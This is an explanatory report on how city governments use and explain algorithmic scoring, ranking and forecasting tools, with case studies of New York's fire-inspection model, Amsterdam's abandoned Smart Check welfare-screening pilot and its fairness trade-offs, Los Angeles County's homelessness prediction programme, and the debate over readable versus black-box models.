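# AI decision support and forecasting in city government: explaining recommendations to officials and residents

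## What these tools do in a city, and who needs an explanation

Decision-support tools in city government are programs that produce scores, rankings, forecasts or written advice to inform decisions for which an official remains responsible. Cities use them to choose buildings for inspection, allocate housing vouchers and caseworkers, pick files for a second look and, more recently, draft answers for staff and residents. Some tools simply add up points. Others are statistical models that analysts fit to years of records, or large language models, the kind of AI that writes text. Explaining such a tool means giving the people who act on its output, or live with the results, enough information to judge that output for themselves. How much they need depends on who they are and on how much the city lets the software do on its own.

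### From fire records to a knock on the door

New York City's fire department has about 330,000 buildings to inspect. Since November 2019 it has used a model called ALARM (A Learning Approach to Risk Modeling) to set the order of inspections. The department's entry in the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes the steps in this process.

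Analysts build ALARM from dispatch records for fire and ambulance calls, building characteristics, complaints to 311 (the city's non-emergency line), felony crimes, census data and records of civilian injuries. Each month they train the model on five years of incidents. One part estimates the probability that a structural fire will start in a given building. The other calculates a risk ratio for civilian injury or death from the building's characteristics, past incidents and nearby felonies. The department combines the two into a score from one (highest risk) to nine, and within each score it puts the buildings with more residents first. Schedulers use the resulting list to send crews to buildings.

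ALARM's output is a recommendation, meaning that it points to an action, in this case inspecting one building before another. People chose to count injuries as well as ignitions and to break ties by population, so the data alone does not determine a building's place in the queue. A landlord who asks "why my building, and why now?" could get an accurate account of the model and still not learn the reason, which may be that two hundred people live in the building and that moved it ahead in a tie.

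Inspectors can also supply the data. Government Technology reported that under FireCast, the department's earlier scoring engine, inspectors entered their findings at the end of the day's inspections and the software recalculated each building's risk.

### What New York counts as an algorithmic tool

Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) places New York among the few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use. The duty comes from New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022), which requires an annual report on "algorithmic tools". The technology office breaks the legal definition into three tests, and a tool has to pass all of them:

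1. Data analysis: the tool uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method.
2. Decision-making: the tool makes decisions, or helps staff make them.
3. Public impact: those decisions materially affect people's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including their access to city services.

The office gives examples of tools that fall just outside its definition. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down next does not meet the public impact criterion. A regression study that researchers give agency leaders for review does not meet the decision-making criterion, because nobody applies it to cases. An online form that applies eligibility criteria from state law is excluded because applying fixed criteria is not data analysis, even though the form helps decide who gets a benefit and the stakes for the applicant are real. A chatbot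 that answers residents' questions does meet the definition.

So the definition depends partly on how someone arrived at a rule, and only partly on what the rule does to people. A resident turned away by a web form needs a reason as much as one turned away by a machine-learning score. The category also differs from AI. At a City Council hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), Alex Foard of the technology office said that some algorithmic tools are not AI, and some uses of AI are not algorithmic tools.

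Nineteen New York City agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up 56% from 55 the year before. In 2022, 11 agencies reported 31. Only 28 of the 86 entries give 2025 as the year of first use, so the latest increase did not come entirely from new software. Not all of the tools make judgements about New Yorkers. Thirteen of the health department's 17 entries are laboratory programs for assembling and comparing genetic sequences, and other agencies list Zoom captions and Photoshop.

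### Kinds of output

The tools that do bear on decisions about people and buildings mostly produce one of four things.

*Scoring* tools produce a number, such as the score from 0 to 100 that New York's Tenant Harassment Risk Model gives each residential building. The model combines separate scores for construction, eviction, financial distress and physical distress, and outreach workers use the result to choose where to knock on doors.

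*Classification* produces a category. The city's jail system labels newly admitted people "high" or "low" risk of reoffending, using five facts, including prior admissions and self-reported homelessness. Staff offer the "high" group extra help with re-entry.

*Ranking* produces an ordered list. Data Science for Social Good's *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections* describes a system that picks out the 100 highest-risk properties each month for the fire department in Paterson, New Jersey.

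*Forecasting* estimates future values from a series of past ones. New York's child welfare agency, for example, projects caseloads by borough to decide where to assign new social workers.

A tool that estimates a probability easily turns into one that sorts people into groups. The technology office gives the example of a model that computes the probability that a person will be at risk of homelessness within 24 months. People above 20% count as high risk, those from 5% to 20% as medium, and those below 5% as low. These thresholds discard information. Somebody at 21% is in the same high-risk group as somebody at 80%, while somebody at 19% is in the medium group even though the model barely distinguishes them from the person at 21%. An explanation that covers only the probability leaves out the fact that a person chose the 20% threshold.

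Showing users less information can be the right choice. *Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?* describes how The Lab @ DC, a research team in the Washington, DC government, built a dashboard of fire-risk scores for inspectors. After a field trial and several rounds of user testing, the team replaced each building's score with a label, "high" for the higher-scoring half of buildings and "low" for the rest.

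Written advice from language models fits none of these kinds well. A paragraph of advice has no threshold that a council could debate, and it may contain several recommendations. New York's health department runs HELIX, which lets staff question a language model and can base the answers on approved documents. Some of the output may reach the public. The city's technology office classifies HELIX as "data transformation", its category for any computation that fits nowhere else, which includes 30 of the 86 tools. The city's MyCity chatbot answered residents and business owners directly until the city shut it down in February 2026. Other cities have similar systems. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) mentions Boston's Launchpad, a front end to a language model, and BidBot, a custom tool for a narrower job.

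### Four levels of autonomy

The same output can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on what happens next. New York asks agencies to place each tool on one of four levels, and its technology office uses a score for a resident's need for supportive services to illustrate every level.

| Level | What the tool does | What happens to the needs score |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Does not act on its output | A case manager weighs it with other information, or ignores it |
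| Supervised | Acts only with an employee's permission | The case manager locks the score in or enters a different rating |
| Monitored | Acts unless an employee overrides it | The score stands unless a manager replaces it and records the reason |
| Fully autonomous | Acts without any employee | The software enrolls everyone whose score meets the threshold |

The score could be identical in every row. If an employee does nothing, however, the score has no effect under supervision but takes effect under monitoring. This will happen often in a busy office, so the difference between the two levels probably matters more than their similar names suggest.

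New York's Homebase program, which tries to keep households out of the shelter system, uses a needs score at the monitored level. It asks applicants about their housing, their history of disruption and their past shelter stays, and each answer carries points. Households that reach the threshold can get financial assistance and case management, while the others get a brief service. Workers can override only a limited number of results, and they need a supervisor's permission, which makes the process much stricter than the textbook version in the table.

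Agencies classed 40 of their 86 tools as informative, 23 as supervised, 11 as monitored and 12 as fully autonomous. A tool's autonomy is a poor guide to how much is at stake when it is used. Most of the fully autonomous tools do low-stakes work. Five caption or transcribe speech, two translate web pages, three answer questions, one measures street flooding from traffic cameras and one shows families their child's chances of admission to a high school. Homebase, which is one level less autonomous, helps decide who gets rent assistance.

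A tool's classification is not always a clear guide to its influence. The fire department classes ALARM as informative, which the city defines as output that employees can use or disregard at will. Yet the scores set the inspection schedule. The department's earlier system went further and scheduled buildings automatically after scoring them, according to Route Fifty's *How FDNY uses analytics to find potential fire traps* (2013). Crews who receive a list of addresses may never see the scores, and so have no chance to disregard them.

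### Four audiences

People ask for "an explanation" as if one document could serve everybody. It can't, because they need to do different things with it.

A caseworker or inspector has to act on one case, often the same day. The explanation should let them spot an input that is wrong or out of date and judge whether they know something the model had no data on. It should also point to something they can act on. The Lab @ DC found that Washington's fire inspectors may not always enter apartment kitchens, one of the places where fires are most likely to start. An explanation based on kitchen fires may be correct but useless to an inspector who can't enter the kitchen.

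Some agencies don't show the score to front-line staff. New York's child welfare agency ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. Its quality-assurance unit, which can do about 3,000 reviews a year, uses the ranking to choose among roughly 50,000 investigations. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, so they can't rely on them, though a reviewer who knows how the unit picks cases can guess that the score was high.

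Managers and council members mostly decide whether to keep the tool, where to set the threshold and how many staff to assign to it, rather than what to do about a single family or building. They therefore need to know what the model predicts, how often it is wrong and for whom, and whether it beats what the city did before. The social services department justifies its Homebase questionnaire by citing research in which staff could not accurately predict who would enter a shelter. If that is right, it is a strong argument for the score, and a council member should be able to ask for the study. Managers and council members also oversee spending, but citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024) shows that agencies do not have to disclose what they paid for a tool, which emerged when Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez questioned the technology office about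 the reporting law.

Affected residents need an explanation that lets them check the facts and contest the result. A Homebase applicant who falls short of the threshold needs to know which answers counted so that she can point out, for example, a shelter stay that the worker failed to record. Sometimes residents make the decision themselves. While New York families fill in high school applications, the city's website shows them a "high", "medium" or "low" chance of an offer at each school. A parent who considers crossing a school off the list because of a "low" needs to know what went into that rating and how far to trust it, much as an inspector does with a risk score.

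An outside auditor or journalist needs to be able to check the city's account independently. For that, the reasons for one decision are much less useful than the exact definition of the predicted outcome, the data, the model version in use on a given date, the error rates and a record of how often staff departed from the output. Much of this information is unavailable when a vendor owns the model. Many entries in New York's list describe the training data as proprietary, and the city's Department of Investigation does not disclose who supplies its facial recognition software.

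### Institutional judgement, and why a city owes reasons

Besides the judgement of individual officials, a city exercises institutional judgement through its law, professional practice, local knowledge and elected bodies. This often settles questions that a model cannot. New York's public schools, for example, rate teachers partly with a weighted average of scores from classroom observation. Pilot data informed the weights, but the city and the unions set them through collective bargaining. A statistician might well find weights that predict better, but the parties' agreement on the current weights is part of what makes the rating legitimate. The experts behind the National Academies consultation sensibly want AI to complement human judgement and reflect community values, and the bargained weights are a concrete example of an institution pursuing that general aim.

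Institutional judgement also brings obligations that a private firm may not have. A shop can rank its customers without telling them, and a customer who dislikes the treatment can go elsewhere, but residents can't switch to another fire department. Some private firms must also explain their decisions. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. But a city's duties are broader and come from several sources.

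The law on individual decisions is one reason cities need to explain these tools' recommendations. The United States Constitution forbids governments to take away liberty or property without due process, and courts have treated welfare benefits that a person already receives as a form of property. An agency that stops such a benefit because of a score must therefore be able to justify the decision with more than the fact that a computer flagged the case.

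A tool's inputs can also become public records that members of the public may ask to see. New York's 311 app, for example, now suggests a complaint category from a resident's photo, and the city stores those photos to comply with the state's Freedom of Information Law.

Elected bodies can also demand an explanation before anyone complains. In 2024, the terms attached to the New York jail system's budget began to require a formal, public forecast of the jail population. The department published the first forecast in January 2025 and has updated it every six months since.

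Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared thirty cases across federal, state and city government and found that cities mostly use AI for everyday services, while federal agencies lean towards surveillance and enforcement. The cases are illustrative rather than representative, and New York's list includes facial recognition and a child-safety ranking, so cities also use AI for surveillance and enforcement. Dedyaev also describes local oversight as often informal and inconsistent because local governments lack capacity. In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) backed an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that would analyze agencies' tools, take public comment and order corrections. City & State (2026) reported that by July 2026 the city was overdue in creating it.

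## Choosing what to predict and testing the tool before relying on it

Before an official sees a score, analysts and managers have made most of the choices that an overseer would want to question. They have picked the outcome the model predicts and the past decisions it learns from, and they have accepted some number of wrong flags. Amsterdam made these choices with unusual care when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants, and gave it up in November 2023. The city shared its test results with journalists, so outsiders can follow what happened in detail.

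### The steps in order

1. Name the decision. "Find welfare fraud" is an ambition. "Send this application to an investigator, or process it as usual" is a decision that a particular official makes.
2. Choose the target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict.
3. Ask who produced the labels, meaning the outcomes attached to past cases, and which cases never got one.
4. Set the threshold above which staff act on a score. It should reflect how many cases they can handle and what a wrong flag costs the person.
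5. Choose the error measures, overall and for each group of residents, before anyone sees results.
6. Run the tool without consequences. Experts check its output on real cases, including a random sample of those it did not flag, and nothing changes for the people concerned.
7. Run a live pilot next to the existing process, so that the city can compare the two.
8. Decide whether to continue by criteria fixed before the pilot, with numbers in them.

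If a city chooses the wrong thing to predict, no later step can fix the mistake. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply for it. Such a model might use many of the same records. Choosing which model to build is a political decision that an accuracy test can't settle.

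### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

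The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The city left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose score is a sum of readable contributions. Applications that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

The model's target was that label, which is not the same as fraud. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct the paperwork. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Analysts trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the data included no outcomes for applicants the city had not chosen to investigate, even if they had made mistakes. Worse, if employees had wrongly labelled foreigners' applications more often, the model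 would have learned to score those applications higher, and a test against the same labels would have counted the high scores as correct.

A city's records of its own past actions can be misleading targets for prediction. Arrests depend on where police patrol, and building violations depend on who complains and where inspectors go. Records from homelessness services miss people who sleep in a car and never ask for help. A model may predict any of these records well and still send staff back to the places they were already watching. Random checks on low-scoring cases would help correct this, but they would also subject some people to inspections that nothing in their files suggests they need.

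### Why a threshold can be wrong from the first day

Lighthouse Reports also found that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people. It is easy to underestimate how much such a difference affects the threshold.

Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applications merit investigation, and that the cases are otherwise alike. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated on the training data, so about 56% of the training cases it scores at 0.56, the threshold for flagging, merit investigation. This is equivalent to odds of 1.27 to 1. Real applications start from odds of 7 to 93 instead of even odds, so the true odds at that score are 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of 9%. About ten in eleven flags at that score would therefore be wrong. For 56% of the real applications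 scored at the threshold to merit investigation, the city would have to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share that should have been flagged, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But Lighthouse also concluded from the results that the threshold in the live pilot was too low.

### The residents' council says no

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. They also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without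 transparency or democratic control.

The team dropped age and some other variables and continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was too much emotion in the group and that its members feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

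De Koning's explanation also leaves out the council's strong argument about proportion. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, a screen that catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones in every 1,000, so about four in five flags would fall on honest people. Fraud alone can't justify such a screen, but a city can still defend it, especially if the screen also catches innocent errors that would later leave people in debt.

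### The first test and four ways to read it

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

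The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few governments do before they adopt a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city therefore had to choose between two biased processes, and the model's bias fell more heavily on groups that the city considered vulnerable.

Lighthouse Reports published detailed results for the original model. The first four rows below are its percentages. The last two follow from them.

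| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate: share who merited investigation | 47% | 60% |
| Sensitivity: share flagged among those who merited investigation | 44% | 59% |

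For every 100 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 13.7, which was 25.86% of those who did not merit investigation. About 53 applicants therefore did not merit investigation and about 47 did, a base rate of about 47%. The model flagged 34.58 applicants in total, so it correctly flagged 20.9 of those 47, or 44%. Both groups' base rates are far above 7%, so they describe the sample and its labels rather than welfare applicants in general.

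The model was much more likely to flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant than an innocent Dutch one, but the Dutch applicants it flagged were more likely to be innocent than the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. A council member who hears only one of these facts will misjudge which group the model treats worse.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unjustified investigations do harm and that the city should spread this burden evenly. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this measure focused on the efficiency of the predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

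### How the measures hang together

Some of these figures constrain one another. Call the base rate p and the sensitivity s. Correct flags then make up s × p of the group. Let v be the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. All flags together make up s × p / v of the group, and the wrong ones make up s × p × (1 − v) / v. To get the false positive rate, divide the wrong flags by the share of people who did not merit investigation, which is 1 − p:

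false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

For the Dutch applicants this gives 0.887 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 26%. For the others it gives 1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592, or about 44%. The difference in base rates, the first factor, contributes most to the gap. The model's higher sensitivity for non-Dutch applicants also widens the gap, while its higher precision for them narrows it.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the equation to analyse COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In that data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ and the tool is imperfect, precision, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the two groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) restates a related theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan,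 which shows that a tool can have equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups only in special cases, such as when it predicts perfectly.

A city can still equalise two of the three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 nearly equalises both kinds of error, bringing its false positive rate to 26.9% and its rate of missed cases to 26.6%, against 28.2% in the first group. But this lowers precision in the second group. By the equation above, only about 54% of its flags are now correct, against 73% in the first.

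### What the equation does not rule out

A model that starts with gaps on all three fairness measures can often narrow every one, although it is mathematically impossible to achieve perfect equality on all three at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares fairness work to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

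Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the original model caught about 209 of the 470 Dutch applicants who merited investigation and wrongly flagged about 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who did not. Suppose better records let it catch 45 more of those Dutch applicants and wrongly flag 17 fewer of those non-Dutch applicants, with everything else unchanged. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14, the gap in the share of flags that are wrong from 6 to 4, and the gap in sensitivity from 15 to 5. The gap in the share of applicants flagged also shrinks, and the model treats no innocent applicant worse than before.

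Amsterdam's own measure doesn't appear in the equation. If a model flags 10% of each group and a third of the flags in each group are wrong, then the same share of each group is wrongly flagged. But if the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates will differ too.

The conflict is unavoidable when nobody can improve the predictions and the city can only move thresholds. Officials then have to decide which error matters most, which depends on what happens after a case is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test, while wrong flags may matter most in a decision to detain someone.

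Even a well-chosen rate can mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that the false positive rate falls if its denominator grows while the number of wrongly flagged people stays the same. A welfare office could therefore lower a group's rate by attracting many more obviously low-risk applicants from that group, without sparing anyone an investigation. The paper also shows that making predictions worse can sometimes lower a group's rate. Officials should ask for the counts behind a percentage before treating a lower rate as an improvement.

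### The reweighting and the live pilot

Amsterdam's team responded to the first test by reweighting the training data. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, analysts gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakens the link between nationality and the label, so inputs that stand in for nationality become less useful for predicting the label.

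The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, making the share of applicants who were wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western groups. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The disadvantage also grew for full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. De Zwart had warned of a similar problem, that a correction for migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, migrant women.

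Still, internal tests showed a 20% gain in accuracy over caseworkers, and de Koning thought the results justified continuing. Elected city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

Sources give different dates for when it ran. Çapkurt's legal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), which draws on the city's final evaluation, gives April to August 2023, as does openresearch.amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and the city's notice in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry announced April to July. The dates in the city's later accounts, April to August, are probably right.

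The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about 26%. Staff then completed a checklist for each flagged case before anyone opened a full investigation. According to Lighthouse, investigations mostly increased, and their chance of finding a real problem barely changed from the old process. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals.

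The city's accounts are more favorable. Çapkurt reports that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process, and openresearch.amsterdam reports that false positives fell. Both describe the findings on bias as uncertain. The 26% flag rate makes the promise of fewer investigations hard to believe, unless the checklist removed most of the flagged cases.

It is also unclear how anyone could fairly compare the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse's technical account describes the model as fully replacing the old process. If the technical account is right, the city had no current caseworker results to compare with the model's.

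The pilot may have been too small to show whether the tool was biased. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. A reversal in a sample of this size is a reason to worry and to collect more data, but it is weak evidence of a lasting bias against women.

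### The decision to stop

Members of the project team wanted to continue. De Koning suggested about 12 more months of testing and refinement. De Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough need for the tool to justify it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

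The alderman's reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt seems right to object that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and that the real question is how much of it is acceptable. The goals listed for the pilot on openresearch.amsterdam were to detect more unlawful applications, reduce false positives, reduce bias and make decisions more explainable, but no target amounts were given. If the city had set a maximum gap between groups and a minimum share of correct flags in advance, and used a sample large enough to measure both, it could have decided whether to keep the model based on those limits.

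The alderman's standard also does not account for the effect of stopping, which sent applications back to caseworkers whose errors, by the city's own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called going back to the caseworkers a decision in its own right. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by either result, because the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

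### Whether acting on a good prediction helps

A tool could pass all of these tests and still help nobody, because predicting an outcome is different from changing it. Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit illustrates the difference well, partly because its researchers openly say what they don't know yet.

The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built a model that uses linked county records to identify people likely to become homeless. Staff at the Homelessness Prevention Unit contact these people, and those who enrol get four to six months of case management and an average of $6,469 in financial help. According to the lab's paper *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, people on the model's high-risk list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of the eligible population.

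Residents on the list are offered help, so the error to worry about is leaving out someone who will become homeless. In test data from 2019, the list missed 56% of the Black residents who became homeless, 63% of the white residents and 65% of the Hispanic or Latino residents. The lab left this difference in place, reasoning that discrimination has long put Black residents at greater risk of homelessness. That is a policy judgement, and the lab was right to state it openly.

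None of this shows whether the county's help works. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, followed 1,620 people whom staff tried to reach between May 2022 and February 2023. Of these, 335 enrolled and 1,285 did not. Over 18 months, 1.8% of the enrolled group entered interim housing or had contact with a street outreach programme, compared with an adjusted 6.2% of the others. This is the 71% reduction in the report's headline. Among the 335 who enrolled, it means about 6 people, compared with about 21 at the others' adjusted rate.

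The people who enrolled were already different from those who did not: they were more often women and had fewer past jail bookings. The researchers adjusted for those differences, but not for facts missing from the records. For example, someone in the middle of an eviction may be harder to reach by phone and more likely to lose their home, which would make the programme look good even if it did nothing.

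The groups also differed much less on the broader outcome, any record of homelessness, which is the main outcome for both the model and the formal trial. The share was 26.6% in the enrolled group and 30.9% in the other, a relative difference of 14% that was not statistically significant.

A second analysis is more persuasive. Throughout the pilot, the unit's managers had a policy of assigning people to case managers at random, except that they matched families and Spanish speakers with specialists. Some case managers enrolled far more of their clients than others. People assigned to a case manager whose enrolment rate was 13.3 percentage points higher were 1.8 points less likely to use interim housing or street outreach. Selection can't easily explain this difference, but case managers who are good at enrolling people may also be better at the rest of their job. The estimated effect on any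 recorded homelessness was again too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Success rates without a comparison group deserve less weight. Janey Rountree, the lab's executive director, told LAist that 90% of people complete the programme and are still housed. She also said the model identifies people with about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless, which LAist describes as a risk over 18 months. So about three quarters would be expected to stay housed for those 18 months without help, and the programme lasts only four to six months.

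A randomised trial has been running since February 2023. Staff contact people in one group but not the other, and random assignment makes the groups comparable even on facts that no agency records. Because about 65% of the people assigned to the programme never enrol, the researchers need around 1,000 enrolments to detect an effect, followed by 18 months of observation, and they expect results in 2027. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* still lists the study as ongoing, with the July 2025 report as its latest result. The county spends a little over $12,000 per enrolled household, so if the trial finds no benefit, the county will have good reason to change what case managers offer, even if the model is accurate.

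## Explaining a score or ranking to the official who uses it

Even a well-tested tool gives an official only a number or a place in a queue. To judge that output, the official needs to know how the tool reached it in that case. A city can use a model that people can read, such as a points scorecard, so that the calculation itself explains the score. Or it can use a more complex model and run a separate method afterwards to explain each score.

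In this invented example, a city's model estimates the probability that an inspector would find a serious fire hazard at 12 Mill Street. The building has an open wiring violation (input A), and tenants complained last winter that they had no heat (input B). People without heat often plug in electric heaters, which is especially dangerous when the wiring is bad, so the two problems together are worse than either alone.

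| Building | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.10 |
| Wiring violation only (A) | 0.25 |
| Heat complaints only (B) | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.50 |

The city inspects a building early if it scores 0.30 or more. That puts 12 Mill Street on the list, and the inspector would like to know why.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using black boxes for serious decisions when a readable model would do the job. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Designers make a model readable by restricting its form so that people can follow it, for example by limiting it to a handful of inputs.

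Rudin thinks that requiring a model to be understandable often does not make it less accurate on tables of meaningful records, though many people assume it must. Such tables make up much of the data that cities hold. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance significantly by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

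Rudin also distrusts explanations from a second, simpler model. If the simple model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the official can't tell which. Even full agreement would not show that the two models use the same inputs. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a model to the scores from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, and that age and criminal history could produce the same pattern because they are correlated with race.

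Officials also know things that are not in the database. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission. A readable model would make it obvious and leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and prior offenses had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

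### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent tests suggest that readable models are usually less accurate than complex ones, though often not by much. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets by how often each ranked a positive case above a negative one. Four types of complex model averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. The additive model therefore put about 17 more pairs per 1,000 in the wrong order than the complex models did on average. The gap to the best complex model was probably larger, since 0.917 averages all four types.

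The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) is less favorable to the explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that Amsterdam used. It rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead on this scale means an expected win rate of about 91%. The explainable boosting machine scored 1292 and LightGBM, which adds up the results of many decision trees, scored 1532, so LightGBM should win about four in five comparisons between them.

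Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one. TabArena also measures how far each method falls behind the best one on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. These differences may or may not matter to a department that can inspect only a few hundred buildings a month.

Rudin's claim that algorithms differ little on tabular data was easier to defend in 2018, because complex models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) reports on foundation models for tables, which developers train in advance to make predictions on new datasets. In the paper's ranking of 99 methods, Kumo-Tabular won about 95% of its comparisons. In another comparison, the best method's error was on average about 22% lower than LightGBM's.

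No single readable model is best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an inspector will find a hazard. An analyst therefore has to try several methods on the city's own records.

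A city can also use different models for easy and hard cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for decisions about donated kidneys in which readable rules settled 93.5% of cases. The system's decisions cost 9.1% more on average than a black-box model's, but the rules added almost nothing to the cost when the system was most certain.

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had to make this choice for its property taxes. *model-res-avm* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2023), the public documentation of the county's home valuation model, says staff chose LightGBM partly because it was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. It also says LightGBM is relatively hard to explain. The documentation lists linear models among the alternatives staff tried, but not an explainable boosting machine, so the county may have given up more readability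 than it needed to.

Rudin proposed that any organization introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems the right minimum for a city, because it gives council members a number to weigh instead of a general argument. But the number measures how well a model reproduces recorded outcomes, and Amsterdam's experience shows that the records may be unreliable.

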